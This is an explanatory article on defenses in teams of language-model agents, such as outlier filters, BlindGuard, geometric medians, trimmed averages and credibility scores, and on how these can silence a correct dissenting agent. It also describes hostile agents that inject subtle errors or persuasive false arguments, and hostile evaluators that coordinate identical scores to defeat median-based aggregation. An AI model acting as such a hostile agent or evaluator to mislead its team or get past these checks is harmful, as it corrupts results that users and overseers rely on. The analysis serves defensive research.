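# Defenses that silence the agent who is right: outlier filters and correct dissent in language-model teams

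## How defenses against faulty agents work, and when the outlier is right

A team of language-model agents is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that work on the same problem and read one another's messages. Developers use these teams to check facts, review code and grade the output of other models. An agent may be faulty because its underlying model is weak, it has misread the task, or an attacker controls it. A common protection is an outlier filter, which is any rule that ignores, downweights or isolates an agent because its answer, message or behavior differs from the group's. But a correct dissenter, an agent that gives the right answer while the majority gives a wrong one, also differs from the group, so a filter based only on difference treats it like a faulty agent.

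### Debate, voting and filtering

The simplest way to combine several agents' answers is to take the one most of them give. In multi-agent debate, the agents first read one another's answers and revise their own before settling on one. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure that later experiments build on in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They gave three copies of a ChatGPT model a question, pasted each copy's reply into the prompts of the other two, asked all three for an updated answer, and stopped after two rounds. On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote of three got 69.0%, and the debate got 81.8%, so most of the gain came from agents reading one another's answers. In one multiple-choice example, the three agents started with three different answers, only one of them correct, and all gave the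 correct one after a single exchange.

Mistakes spread through the same channel. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a majority vote after each debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. A team of two Llama-3.1-8B agents and one weaker Mistral-7B agent lost 8.0 points through debate on common-sense questions, 8.2 on general knowledge and 6.8 on grade-school mathematics. A team of three Llama agents lost 4.4, 3.8 and 3.4. The difference between the two teams is only suggestive, since each figure rests on 100 sampled questions over five random seeds, with standard errors of up to about four points. A team of two stronger GPT-4o-mini agents and the same Mistral model lost at most 2.2 points. The Mistral agent was merely weak, whereas a hostile agent can choose its argument to persuade and put it in every other agent's prompt in every round.

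A filter can ignore a suspected faulty agent by dropping its reply from the count or from the next round's prompts. It can also downweight the agent, so that its answer or message counts for less than the others', or isolate it, so that the others no longer receive its messages. These rules rely on the honest-majority assumption, which is that more than half of the agents are not faulty. That assumption is not quite enough for question answering, because most of the agents can be wrong about a question even when all of them are honest and working properly.

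### Why agreement counts as evidence

The usual reason for trusting the majority is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives the conditions: all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and each votes independently of the others and of any outside influence. If each of $n$ agents is right with probability $a$, the majority is right with probability

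$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{n-k}.$$

When $a$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with every added pair of agents and approaches 1. Take three agents that are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such agents, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

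That figure averages over all questions, including the many on which nobody disagrees. A filter acts only when somebody does, and there the theorem offers a good deal less. A formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right once the votes are in:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-a}{a}\right)^{d}},$$

where $d$ is the margin, the number of votes by which the majority leads. In a 2–1 split $d$ is 1 and the expression reduces to $a$. Three agents that are each right 70% of the time thus produce a lone dissenter that is right in 30% of their splits, even if every condition of the theorem holds. In a 4–1 split among five such agents the dissenter is right only about 7% of the time. Silencing one agent of three and silencing one of five are very different bets.

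### Shared mistakes

Independence fails in practice because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, a pattern called correlated errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that the three agents are each right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the harder half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote now reaches only 71%, because voting slightly lowers accuracy on the harder half. Most splits now occur on the hard questions, and the lone agent is right in 47% of all splits, compared with 30% if errors were independent, so its dissent is more worth hearing.

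*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after accounting for shared developers, so using better models from different companies may not solve the problem.

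For the effect on voting there is a formula. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, modeled each agent's judgment as a blend of a component common to all agents and a component of its own. With correlation $\rho$ between the agents' underlying scores, the error of a majority vote does not fall to zero as the committee grows. It falls to

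$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In 174,384 approve-or-reject votes by 28 models, they found an average correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. Put that into the formula with agents that are right 80% of the time, and an infinitely large committee still errs on about 14% of cases, compared with 20% for a single agent. Committees made by sampling one model repeatedly did worse: the samples were near copies in their errors, and a majority of three gained almost nothing. That matters for debate, where a team is often several copies of one model.

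Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the correlation into a number of votes. If $k$ models have an average pairwise error correlation $\bar\phi$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. For nine models from seven families, judging how one sentence relates to another, $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, where independent voting would have given about 94%. Sorting the items by how much human annotators disagreed on them accounted for only 6.8% of that gap, so the items that were hard for people explain little of the shared failure. One weakness is that the "right" answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators, and on ambiguous sentences some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

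Even when agents' errors are correlated, at least one agent may be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, while at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. About 14% of the questions were therefore minority-correct cases, in which the majority vote was wrong but at least one agent was right. Some of those right answers were luck, since fifteen models guessing among a few options will often include a correct guess. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote among three classifiers built on the same model but given different inputs reached 87.7%, better than any of them alone, apparently because the different inputs led to different mistakes.

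Discussion might be expected to repair shared mistakes. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, argued that among similar models it tends to fix them in place. In their framework a model reads a question $x$, infers an underlying idea $\theta$, and answers from that idea. The probability of its next reply $z$, after it has read the replies $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the previous round, is proportional to

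$$\sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Without the last product, the formula describes how the model would answer alone. With it, each reply multiplies the weight of the idea it fits best. As an invented example, suppose a model alone favors the correct idea by four to one, and each mistaken reply is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the correct one. Two mistaken replies would make the odds even, and five would make them eight to one against the correct idea.

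Estornell and Liu proved that as a team of identical models grows, the chance that another round of debate changes its leading idea goes to zero, and that expected final accuracy falls as more members share a misconception. They also showed eleven replies to each of four models released between 2022 and 2024, varying how many of the replies gave a particular answer. A model became more likely to give that answer as more of the replies did. The theory assumes that a model treats each repeated reply as new evidence, and the strongest results hold only as teams grow very large. Following the majority is also harmless when the majority is right, which is presumably why plain debate still raised the accuracy of six GPT-3.5 agents on yes-or-no questions from 80% to 84%. One of their remedies passes on only the replies that differ most from one another, roughly the reverse of an outlier filter,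 and it reduced the majority's influence.

### Three routes by which a filter does harm

If the agents' answers are fixed, removing a lone outlier never changes the outcome of a majority vote. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ agents give the same answer and $m$ is more than half of $n$. If a filter removes one agent that gave a different answer, the majority still has its $m$ votes, now out of $n-1$. Any harm the filter does must therefore come from something other than the lost vote. The filter also adds no protection at this stage, since the vote already defeats a lone wrong agent. This reasoning applies to filters that pick the outlier by its answer. A filter that compares wording or behavior can remove a member of the majority and leave a tie.

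First, a filter can do harm during the discussion. A correct dissenter that is outvoted may still persuade the other agents, but not if a filter withholds its message. The lone correct agent in the example from Du and colleagues did persuade the others, although those two also disagreed with each other, so it faced no majority. Filtering can also affect other agents that have the right answer. Wynn and colleagues found that agents most often abandoned a right answer when no peer shared it. This is an instance of harmful conformity, in which an agent gives up a right answer to join a wrong majority. If two agents of five are right and a filter silences one of them, the other no longer sees a peer that shares its answer.

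Harm can also carry over to later questions. Some filters keep a running score for each agent and lower it after every disagreement. In a team of five, two agents might be right against the other three on several early questions and end up with 0.4 of a vote each. If those two and one other agent then answer the next question correctly, and the remaining two give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer would win the weighted vote by 2 to 1.8, although the right one would have won an equal vote by three to two.

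Last, a filter can remove a warning. In Kohli's panel, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the items where any model disagreed. Anyone running such a panel could send the split cases to a human reviewer. A filter that removes the dissenting answer before anyone looks leaves the final answer the same but makes a split case appear unanimous, which hides the reason to doubt it. The 63.1% figure covers splits of every size, so accuracy probably drops less when only one of the nine models dissents.

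### When a filter pays for itself

The route through discussion allows some simple bookkeeping. Consider all disputes in which one agent stands against the rest. Let $p$ be the share of them in which the outlier is right. Let $b$ be the chance that a wrong outlier misleads the group if heard, and $c$ the chance that a right one corrects it. Silencing the outlier saves $b$ in the disputes where it is wrong and forfeits $c$ in the disputes where it is right, so the filter's net gain per dispute is

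$$G = (1-p)\,b - p\,c.$$

The gain is zero at

$$p^{*} = \frac{b}{b+c},$$

and the filter helps only if the outlier is right less often than that.

Suppose the outlier is right in 25 of 100 disputes ($p = 0.25$). If heard, it misleads the group in 10% of the disputes where it is wrong ($b = 0.10$) and corrects the group in 40% of those where it is right ($c = 0.40$). These figures are invented, although one three-model panel did have a correct minority in a quarter of its split votes. The filter would prevent 7.5 errors and 10 corrections, for a net loss of 2.5 right answers per 100 disputes, even though the outlier is wrong three times in four. The filter would break even at $p^{*} = 0.20$.

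How often the outlier must be wrong for a filter to help depends on the ratio of $c$ to $b$, that is, on how much more persuasive a right argument is than a wrong one. If the two are equally persuasive, a filter helps whenever the outlier is wrong more often than right. If a right argument is four times as persuasive, as in the example, the outlier has to be wrong more than 80% of the time. The evidence on this ratio is mixed. Du and colleagues reported large gains on arithmetic, which suggests that right arguments are more persuasive where agents can check one another's working. Wynn and colleagues, with small and mixed models, saw more changes from right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Neither group measured $b$ and $c$ for lone outliers.

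Now suppose the outlier is a hostile agent with a well-made false argument, so that $b$ rises to 0.30 while the other figures stay the same. Wrong outliers would mislead the group in 22.5 of 100 disputes and right ones would still correct it in 10, so the filter would give a net gain of 12.5. The break-even point rises to $p^{*} = 0.43$. The real gain would probably be larger, because a hostile agent is seldom right, which lowers $p$. It would be larger still if being misled does more harm than an ordinary wrong answer, for instance if the team runs malicious code.

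The formula leaves out the lost warning, which makes the filter more harmful, and the effect on later questions, which can help or hurt because the filter reduces the weight of a persistently faulty agent as well as that of a correct dissenter. The formula also treats calm and attack as separate cases, but a filter that is always on operates in both. On these invented figures, the filter loses 2.5 in calm and gains 12.5 under attack, so leaving it on helps overall only if more than one dispute in six occurs under attack.

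## Filters that drop whatever lies farthest from the group

A filter that cannot check which answer is right can use distance from the group as a sign that an agent is faulty, since computing that distance requires neither the correct answer nor examples of past attacks. Some filters measure the distance between messages and cut off the agents whose messages differ most from the rest. Others use robust averaging, which combines numbers while limiting how much a few extreme values can shift the result. Both approaches work well when the faulty agents are few and the other agents are right.

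### How BlindGuard scores an agent

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, built a filter that learns only from conversations among harmless agents. An earlier filter, G-Safeguard, needed labeled examples of hostile agents, which are hard to collect and may not resemble the next attack. BlindGuard scores each agent in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the agent's reply into a vector, so that replies with similar content and wording get similar vectors.
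2. The filter joins this vector to two others, the average for the agents that communicate directly with this one and the average for the whole team.
3. A small neural network compresses the three into a single vector $z_i$.
4. The filter compares $z_i$ with the vectors of all $N$ agents and computes the anomaly score

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The filter then isolates the agents with the highest scores by cutting their links, and the remaining agents answer again without those messages.

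Suppose four agents in a team of five have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.4 to the fifth. Each of the four scores −0.82 and the fifth scores −0.52, so the filter cuts off the fifth whether or not its answer is correct. If two agents dissent together, with the same similarities within and between the camps, the majority score −0.72 each and the dissenters −0.62. Having an ally narrows the gap, but the dissenters still score higher.

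Miao and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacked agent's replies deviate significantly from the team's normal pattern, and their training builds in the same assumption. They had no hostile messages to train on, so they made artificial ones by taking the vectors of some harmless agents and pushing each in a random direction by 80% of its own length. The network learned to place undisturbed vectors close together and disturbed ones far away.

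BlindGuard works fairly well as a defense. The main tests used teams of GPT-4o-mini agents with exactly three compromised members, in four communication layouts and under six sets of attacks. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a compromised agent gets a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. BlindGuard's ranged from 60% to 94% and exceeded 80% in 11 of the 24 combinations. On common-sense questions with corrupted prompts, BlindGuard cut the attack success rate after three rounds from 50.3% to 22.0% in a star layout, where all messages pass through one central agent, and from 42.0% to 30.0% in a random layout. With another kind of attack, it cut the success rate from 29.5% to 5.6% in teams of 20 agents and from 20.9% to 3.8% in teams of 50.

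G-Safeguard did better when it had been trained on labeled examples of the same attack, reaching an AUC of at least 94%. When it was trained on one kind of attack and tested on another, its AUC fell to between 60% and 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. A developer who does not know what attack to expect therefore has a good reason to prefer a filter based on deviation.

Much of the method's performance comes from distance alone. When Miao and colleagues removed the trained network and applied the scoring formula to the raw Sentence-BERT vectors, the AUC on the common-sense questions with corrupted prompts was 66% to 78%, versus 75% to 86% for the full method. In the random layout, the raw vectors did slightly better.

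These tests also set the filter to cut off three agents, the exact number of attackers, which would be unknown in a real deployment. Each time the filter missed an attacker, it therefore cut off a harmless agent instead. A variant with a fixed score threshold, which doesn't need that number, kept attack success at similar levels in most of the settings tested, but Miao and colleagues did not report how many harmless agents it cut off.

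### Harmless agents that reasoned differently

An appendix to the BlindGuard paper examines the filter's errors on one question, about the chance that a boy named Marcus will have to turn in his homework. The filter flagged harmless agents that laid out the calculation in an unusual format, and others that added an assumption of their own, such as that a substitute teacher collects homework half the time. Their messages differed from the dominant way of reasoning in that round, and the filter treated the difference as a sign of attack. It also missed some hostile messages.

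An agent flagged for an unusual format may well agree with the others about the answer. Cutting it off removes a vote from the majority and a useful check, since reaching the same result by a different derivation is better evidence than copying the first. An agent flagged for an extra assumption may have made an error, or it may have noticed a condition that the others overlooked. The filter probably cannot tell these cases apart, because a sentence vector mixes topic, phrasing and conclusion. Miao and colleagues concluded that the method may struggle with harmless variety in reasoning style, but they did not say how often this happens or whether the flagged agents had the right answer.

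In another case, the filter flagged the harmless agent at the center of a star layout. The mistake happened to help, because the central agent could no longer pass an attacker's claim to the rest. It also cut the outer agents off from one another, since they communicate only through the center. That trade-off is reasonable during an attack, but without an attacker it would remove whatever the team gains from discussion.

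Miao and colleagues tested the filter without an attack. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy stayed at 90.0% in three layouts and fell to 88.3% in the fourth. On another set, it stayed at 100% in all four. The scores move in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests about 60 questions per set, so the drop amounts to a single question. These results are evidence that the filter does little damage on easy questions. They are weaker evidence about its effect on correct dissenters, because a team that ends up right 90% or 100% of the time probably seldom starts with a wrong majority.

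### Medians and trimmed averages

Robust averaging comes from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way at all, including telling different things to different peers. An ordinary average gives such a participant unlimited influence, since one absurd value can move the result as far as it likes. The geometric median removes that influence. For values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, which may be single numbers or vectors, it is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

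$$\mathrm{GM}(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \underset{z}{\arg\min} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert z - v_k \rVert.$$

For single numbers this is the ordinary median. If five agents estimate a quantity as 40, 41, 42, 43 and 60, the mean is 45.2 and the median is 42. If the last agent is hostile and raises its estimate to 600, the mean rises to 153.2 but the median stays at 42. Each value pulls on the median equally, however far away it lies, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

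Now suppose the truth is 60 and only the last agent got it right. The median is off by 18 and the mean by 14.8. Neither is accurate, but the last agent's answer moved the mean closer to the truth, and the rule that protects against a hostile agent cancels that movement. In the majority votes discussed earlier, by contrast, removing a lone outlier doesn't change the result.

Trimming applies the same idea inside a network of agents. Each agent sorts the values it receives from its neighbors. Of those above its own value it discards up to $F$ of the highest, and of those below its own value up to $F$ of the lowest, where $F$ is the number of faulty neighbors it wants to withstand. It then averages what remains with its own value and repeats the procedure in the next round. With the five estimates above, every agent connected to every other and $F = 1$, the first round goes as follows:

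| Agent's estimate | Values it discards | Its new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 41.5 |
| 41 | 40 and 60 | 42 |
| 42 | 40 and 60 | 42 |
| 43 | 40 and 60 | 42 |
| 60 | 40 | 46.5 |

The agent at 42 discards the only correct value it received, and so do the other three wrong agents. The correct agent discards just one of four low values, moves most of the way toward them, and reaches 43.1 after a second round. Trimming therefore stops the correct dissenter from influencing the group, which still influences the dissenter.

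The rule's guarantee holds throughout this example. If an agent has at most $F$ faulty neighbors, its trimmed average always stays within the range of the honest values. Here all five agents are honest and their values run from 40 to 60, so 42 is within the range. The guarantee limits how much faulty agents can affect the result, but it doesn't identify which honest value is true.

Whether the honest-majority assumption holds in the example depends on which agents count as faulty. If only agents that break the rules of the procedure count, the assumption holds but is not useful, because the majority is still wrong. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also counts agents that follow the rules but make mistakes, so an honest agent is Byzantine for as long as its answer is wrong. The assumption would be useful under this definition, but it fails here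 because four of the five agents are faulty. A developer cannot tell from the agents' values alone whether the majority is wrong.

### Taking the median of scores instead of answers

The harm in the example comes from applying the median to the answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) applies it to scores of the answers instead. In its system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer a question without seeing one another's answers. Separate evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts and whether its logic holds. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' score vectors, and the answer with the highest result wins.

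The median here limits the influence of an outlying evaluator but does not penalize an outlying answer. If eight workers give the same wrong answer and one gives the right one, the right answer wins as long as most evaluators recognize its quality. The workers also cannot conform to one another, because they never read one another's work. An answer's popularity could still influence the evaluators, because each evaluator's prompt lists all the answers together and an evaluator can see that eight of them agree.

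Jo and Park published the scores from one run with ten workers and nine evaluators, in which one worker and one evaluator were hostile. The hostile evaluator gave 100 out of 100 to the hostile worker and 0 to everyone else. The winning answer, with a median-based score of 88.2, was correct, and the hostile worker's answer came last with 28.5. A plain average of the published scores would have picked the same winner, by 78.9 to 76.8 over the runner-up. The median helped when Jo and Park added more hostile evaluators to the eight honest ones. The system still chose an honest worker's answer with as many as six hostile evaluators, whereas a plain average of the same scores would have failed once there were six.

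The hostile answer won when seven of the fifteen evaluators were hostile, even though the other eight were honest. The definition of the geometric median suggests why. The seven hostile evaluators gave identical scores, so they pulled the median toward a single point with a combined force of seven. The eight honest evaluators disagreed, so they pulled in somewhat different directions, which can bring their combined force below seven. An honest majority may therefore not be enough unless the honest scores nearly coincide. Jo and Park acknowledged that widely varying scores make the median vulnerable, and Lee and colleagues later raised the same objection.

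The evaluators can also be wrong together. In the published run, one incorrect answer scored 83.0, above two correct ones that scored 80.4 and 55.6. Taking the median of scores instead of answers therefore helps a correct dissenter only to the extent that evaluators judge better than workers answer. In this experiment they probably did, since most of the evaluators were much stronger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, while the workers were small open models. A team whose evaluators make the same mistakes as its workers would gain less.

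DecentLLMs got 71 of 100 questions right on a sample from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice problems. Jo and Park compared this with 64 and 50 for two voting methods, which they did not run. They assumed that these methods would accept answers a third of the way and halfway down the evaluators' ranking, respectively, because agents with worse answers would vote for them. The comparison shows that the top-ranked answer is right more often than one farther down, which is evidence that the evaluators' scores carry information about which answers are right. It leaves open how DecentLLMs compares with a real majority vote and how often its winning answer came from a minority.

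### Trimming by quality

Lee and colleagues kept the trimming rule but applied it to ratings of correctness, so an answer's distance from the group plays no part. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent uses its own model to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely its own answer and each neighbor's are to be correct. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-rated neighbors' answers, but only those rated below its own, then writes a new answer after reading the rest. In the earlier example, the agent at 42 would keep the estimate of 60 if it checked the working and found it sound.

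The experiments used seven agents, usually four strong, two weak and one hostile, with $F = 3$. The comparison method, CP-WBFT, relies on agents' self-reported confidence, and the hostile agent always claimed full confidence. On the 500 MATH-500 problems, with all agents connected, Self-Anchored Consensus raised the strong agents' accuracy from 68% to 72% and the weak agents' from 42% to 55%. Under CP-WBFT, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 68% to 47%. The weak agents' gain shows that right answers could pass through the filter to agents that had been wrong. But the strong agents were also the majority in this setup, so an agent with the right answer was usually not the only one that had it.

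A harder test put four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol against three hostile ones on competition mathematics. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, whereas under CP-WBFT it ended at 10%. The defense protected them well, though they lost a few answers that had been right.

The formal guarantee again has a gap, this time because it covers only ratings. Under the stated conditions on the network, every answer an agent keeps has a rating at least as high as the lowest rating it gave to any reliable agent, but a poor judge can rate a wrong answer highly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent that is wrong may give low ratings to correct neighbors, discard their answers and stay wrong. When several agents share a misconception, they may each discard the same correct dissenter's answer. With $F = 3$ and six neighbors, an agent may drop half of the answers it receives,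 although only one of its neighbors is hostile.

Judging quality also takes more computation than measuring distance. With seven agents and six rounds, the method makes 91 model calls, compared with 49 for the same exchange without the rating step. BlindGuard added about 0.03 minutes to a three-round discussion that took 0.53 minutes.

### Agents that have seen different evidence

So far the agents have had the same information and reached different conclusions. But teams often divide the information, and then honest agents ought to differ. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, pointed out that the robust rules were designed to combine model updates in distributed training. Specialists in a language-model team send messages based on different evidence, and an honest one may be an outlier precisely because it saw something the others did not. In a medical team, a radiology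 agent would be in this position if it were the only one that had read the scan.

Their experiments used 65 questions for which no specialist held all the facts. Every specialist received the shared facts, and each remaining fact went to only one of them. The specialists then reported to a coordinator in short written statements, either alone or together with their models' internal memory of what they had read. With internal memory, the coordinator got 21 questions right, and for 10 of these, removing one of the specialists made the answer wrong. With written statements alone, it got 16 right, and the same was true for 7 of them.

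These counts describe the most damaging removal for each question, so they overstate the harm of removing a specialist at random. When Brito and Baquero dropped one designated specialist per question, the team lost no accuracy on average, getting 33.8% right compared with 32.3% for the full team. But a filter that removes whoever differs most may tend to remove the specialist with the unique fact, though the experiments did not measure this.

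Brito and Baquero also did not test a median or a trimmed average of the specialists' contributions. They treated those rules as background and tried other filters. One was a verifier that read each specialist's written statement and rejected the doubtful ones. In a test with one lying specialist per question, it rejected 33 of the 65 liars (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest specialists (47%), so it barely distinguished between them. The team's accuracy fell from 23.1% to 20.0%. Without any attack, the verifier lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 30.8%. Each drop amounts to two questions out of 65, so the rejection rates are the more reliable result.

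The other filter compared the numerical size of the specialists' internal memories. It rejected at most one specialist per question, and only if that specialist's memory was more than 1.25 times the median size of its peers' memories. Against two crude forms of corruption, it caught the corrupted specialist on all 65 questions and restored accuracy from about zero to 33.8% and 38.5%. It rejected none of 253 honest specialists, although each held different evidence, apparently because the size of the memory has little to do with what a specialist has learned. However, it missed subtler tampering that left the size normal. A filter that ignores what agents say can therefore be harmless to dissent, but it protects only against attacks that change something else it measures.

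### What a false-positive rate counts

Papers on these defenses often report a false-positive rate, the share of harmless agents that the filter wrongly removed. A low rate is not evidence that the filter spares dissenters unless some of the harmless agents disagreed with the group during the test.

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, reported a rate of 0%. Their system assigns tasks to agents, keeps a reputation for each and permanently removes those that behave badly. (Reputations and weights that build up over time raise problems of their own.) After each task it computes an anomaly score,

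$$B = 0.30\,(1-s) + 0.25\,(1-q) + 0.25\,(1-V) + 0.10\,(1-M) + 0.10\,D,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not, $q$ is the quality of the output as judged by GPT-4o, $V$ is the result of a verification step, $M$ is the match between the agent's skills and the task, and $D$ measures delay. The system removes an agent when its average over the last five tasks reaches 0.65.

The test was a simulation with 19 honest agents and 3 hostile ones, which began to corrupt their outputs in round 30. By round 50 the system had removed all three hostile agents and none of the honest ones. But none of the score's five terms measures disagreement with other agents, and each task went to a single agent, so there was no group answer to disagree with. The honest agents were also in no danger of removal. Before the attack, the system completed every task with an average quality of 0.85,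 and an honest agent with that quality, a full skill match, no delay and a passed verification has a score of about 0.04. The 0% rate therefore shows that the system did not remove agents that performed well by its own measures, but not how it would treat honest agents that contradicted a majority.

DART might treat correct dissenters well. Its verification can compare an answer with a known solution or run test cases on code, and a right answer passes such checks no matter how many agents disagree. But if a deployment had no independent check and verified answers by their agreement with other agents, a correct dissenter could lose the terms for completion, quality and verification, which add up to 0.80. A run of such tasks would get the dissenter removed.

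Zero removals among 19 honest agents is compatible with a true removal rate of up to about 15%, if the agents count as independent trials. In a separate simulation, Kumal and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.35 caught attackers in 7.3 rounds on average but wrongly removed 13.2% of honest agents. Thresholds of 0.55 and above removed no honest agents but took up to 15.7 rounds to catch attackers.

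A test of how a filter treats correct dissent would run it on cases where only a minority of agents are right and count how often it removes an agent with the right answer. The published evaluations of BlindGuard and DART do not include this count. Brito and Baquero come closer, since their specialists were honest and held different evidence, but they do not report how many of the rejected specialists held the fact that decided the question.

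## Credibility scores and trust weights that lower a dissenter's influence

Most of the filters described so far judge an agent by its latest message. Other defenses score each agent and give less weight to those with low scores, sometimes over many questions. This helps against an agent whose messages look ordinary but keep turning out wrong. It can also harm a correct dissenter, whose lost weight can carry over to later questions. The extent of the harm depends mainly on what lowers the score.

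### What counts as a fault

Suppose a rule gives each of three agents a weight of 1 and halves an agent's weight after every fault. On three questions in a row, one agent gives the right answer and the other two give the same wrong one. If a fault means disagreeing with the majority, the dissenter's weight falls to $0.5^3 = 0.125$, which is 5.9% of the new total of 2.125. If a fault means being wrong, the same answers reduce the other two agents to 0.125 each and leave the dissenter with 80% of the total. The second definition is also risky, because an agent with 80% of the weight decides every later question alone, including those it gets wrong.

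Penalizing agents for disagreeing with the majority works worse when errors are correlated. Suppose two agents are near copies that always agree and are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, while a third makes independent mistakes and is right on 80%. Over 100 questions, the third agent disagrees with the pair 38 times on average and is right in 24 of those disputes. Counting disagreements gives the best agent 38 faults and the copies none, while counting errors gives it 20 and each copy 30.

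Counting disagreement as a fault can also create a loop in which each fault makes the next more likely. In the earlier example of five agents, a wrong answer won the weighted vote by 2 to 1.8 although three agents had given the right one. If the weighted vote defines the group's answer, those three agents each receive a fault for disagreeing with it, and the agents who were wrong gain relative weight.

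### Splitting a reward by contribution

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, designed a score that depends on the quality of the team's answers. Each agent starts with a credibility of 0.5. After question $t$, the team receives a reward $r_t$ between −1 and 1 for its final answer, and the system updates the credibility $C_i$ of each agent:

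$$C_i(t) = C_i(t-1)\,\bigl(1 + \eta\, c_i\, r_t\bigr).$$

Here $c_i$ measures how much agent $i$ contributed to the final answer and $\eta$ is a learning rate. An agent that contributed a lot gains credibility if the answer was good and loses it if the answer was bad.

If the agents don't communicate, the system measures each agent's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average change in reward from adding the agent's answer to each possible subset of the others' answers. If the agents do communicate, removing one would change what the others wrote, so the team would have to repeat the discussion for every subset. A judge model instead reads the discussion log and divides the credit.

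The scores then affect the next final answer. In teams without communication, the system averages the answers' vectors, weighted by credibility, and picks the answer closest to that average. In other teams, a coordinator model receives the answers and scores and writes the final answer.

A judge model, GPT-4o mini, set the reward by grading the team's final answer. The framework also allows grading by a human or against a known solution. The reward does not depend on agreement within the group, so if the judge recognizes that the team's answer is wrong, the agents responsible for it lose credibility and a correct dissenter can keep its credibility.

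Ebrahimi and colleagues published the score changes for two questions that the team got wrong. The numbers fit a learning rate of about 0.1, with each contribution measured against the average share of 0.20. On one question, the judge assigned no contribution to an agent that had held the right answer through five of six exchanges, and the agent's score rose from 0.484 to 0.494. On the other, two agents ended on the right answer but the coordinator chose a wrong one. The judge assigned the largest contribution to one of the two, and its score fell from 0.471 to 0.469. That agent had given the wrong answer earlier, which may explain the judge's decision. But another agent that gave the wrong answer throughout received an average share, and its score did not change.

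A judge that shares the majority's mistake would reverse the intended effect. Suppose it gives a wrong answer the full reward of 1 and splits the credit equally among the majority, four of the five agents. At the same learning rate, the correct dissenter loses 2% of its credibility and each of the others gains 0.5%. About 28 such questions would halve the dissenter's weight relative to the others'. The loop would still reduce the dissenter's influence, though much more slowly than under the halving rule.

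The formula for agents that do not communicate, at least as Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote it, also lowers a correct agent's score when the majority is wrong. Suppose one agent is right and two are wrong, a majority vote decides, and the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a tie or no answer. The right agent's Shapley value is then $2/3$, because adding its answer tends to raise the reward, and each wrong agent's is $-5/6$. The update multiplies these values by the team's reward of −1, so the right agent's score falls and the wrong agents' scores rise. When the team is right, the formula works as intended. The actual program may handle the signs differently, and scoring did raise the accuracy of non-communicating teams by 2 to 6 points on questions with a definite answer.

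### Results with hostile majorities

The main experiments used five small models, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. When pairs of agents communicated at random, credibility scores raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B teams from 65.0% to 75.5% on grade-school mathematics and from 17.5% to 43.0% on multiple-choice mathematics and statistics, compared with the same coordinator without scores. The two honest agents were outnumbered, so the gains are evidence that a score with an outside source of reward can help a correct minority. However, Mistral-7B agents arranged in a chain lost 7 points on open research questions with credibility scores.

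Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed near 31% with one to four hostile agents among the five, while the simpler methods never exceeded 24%. The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%.
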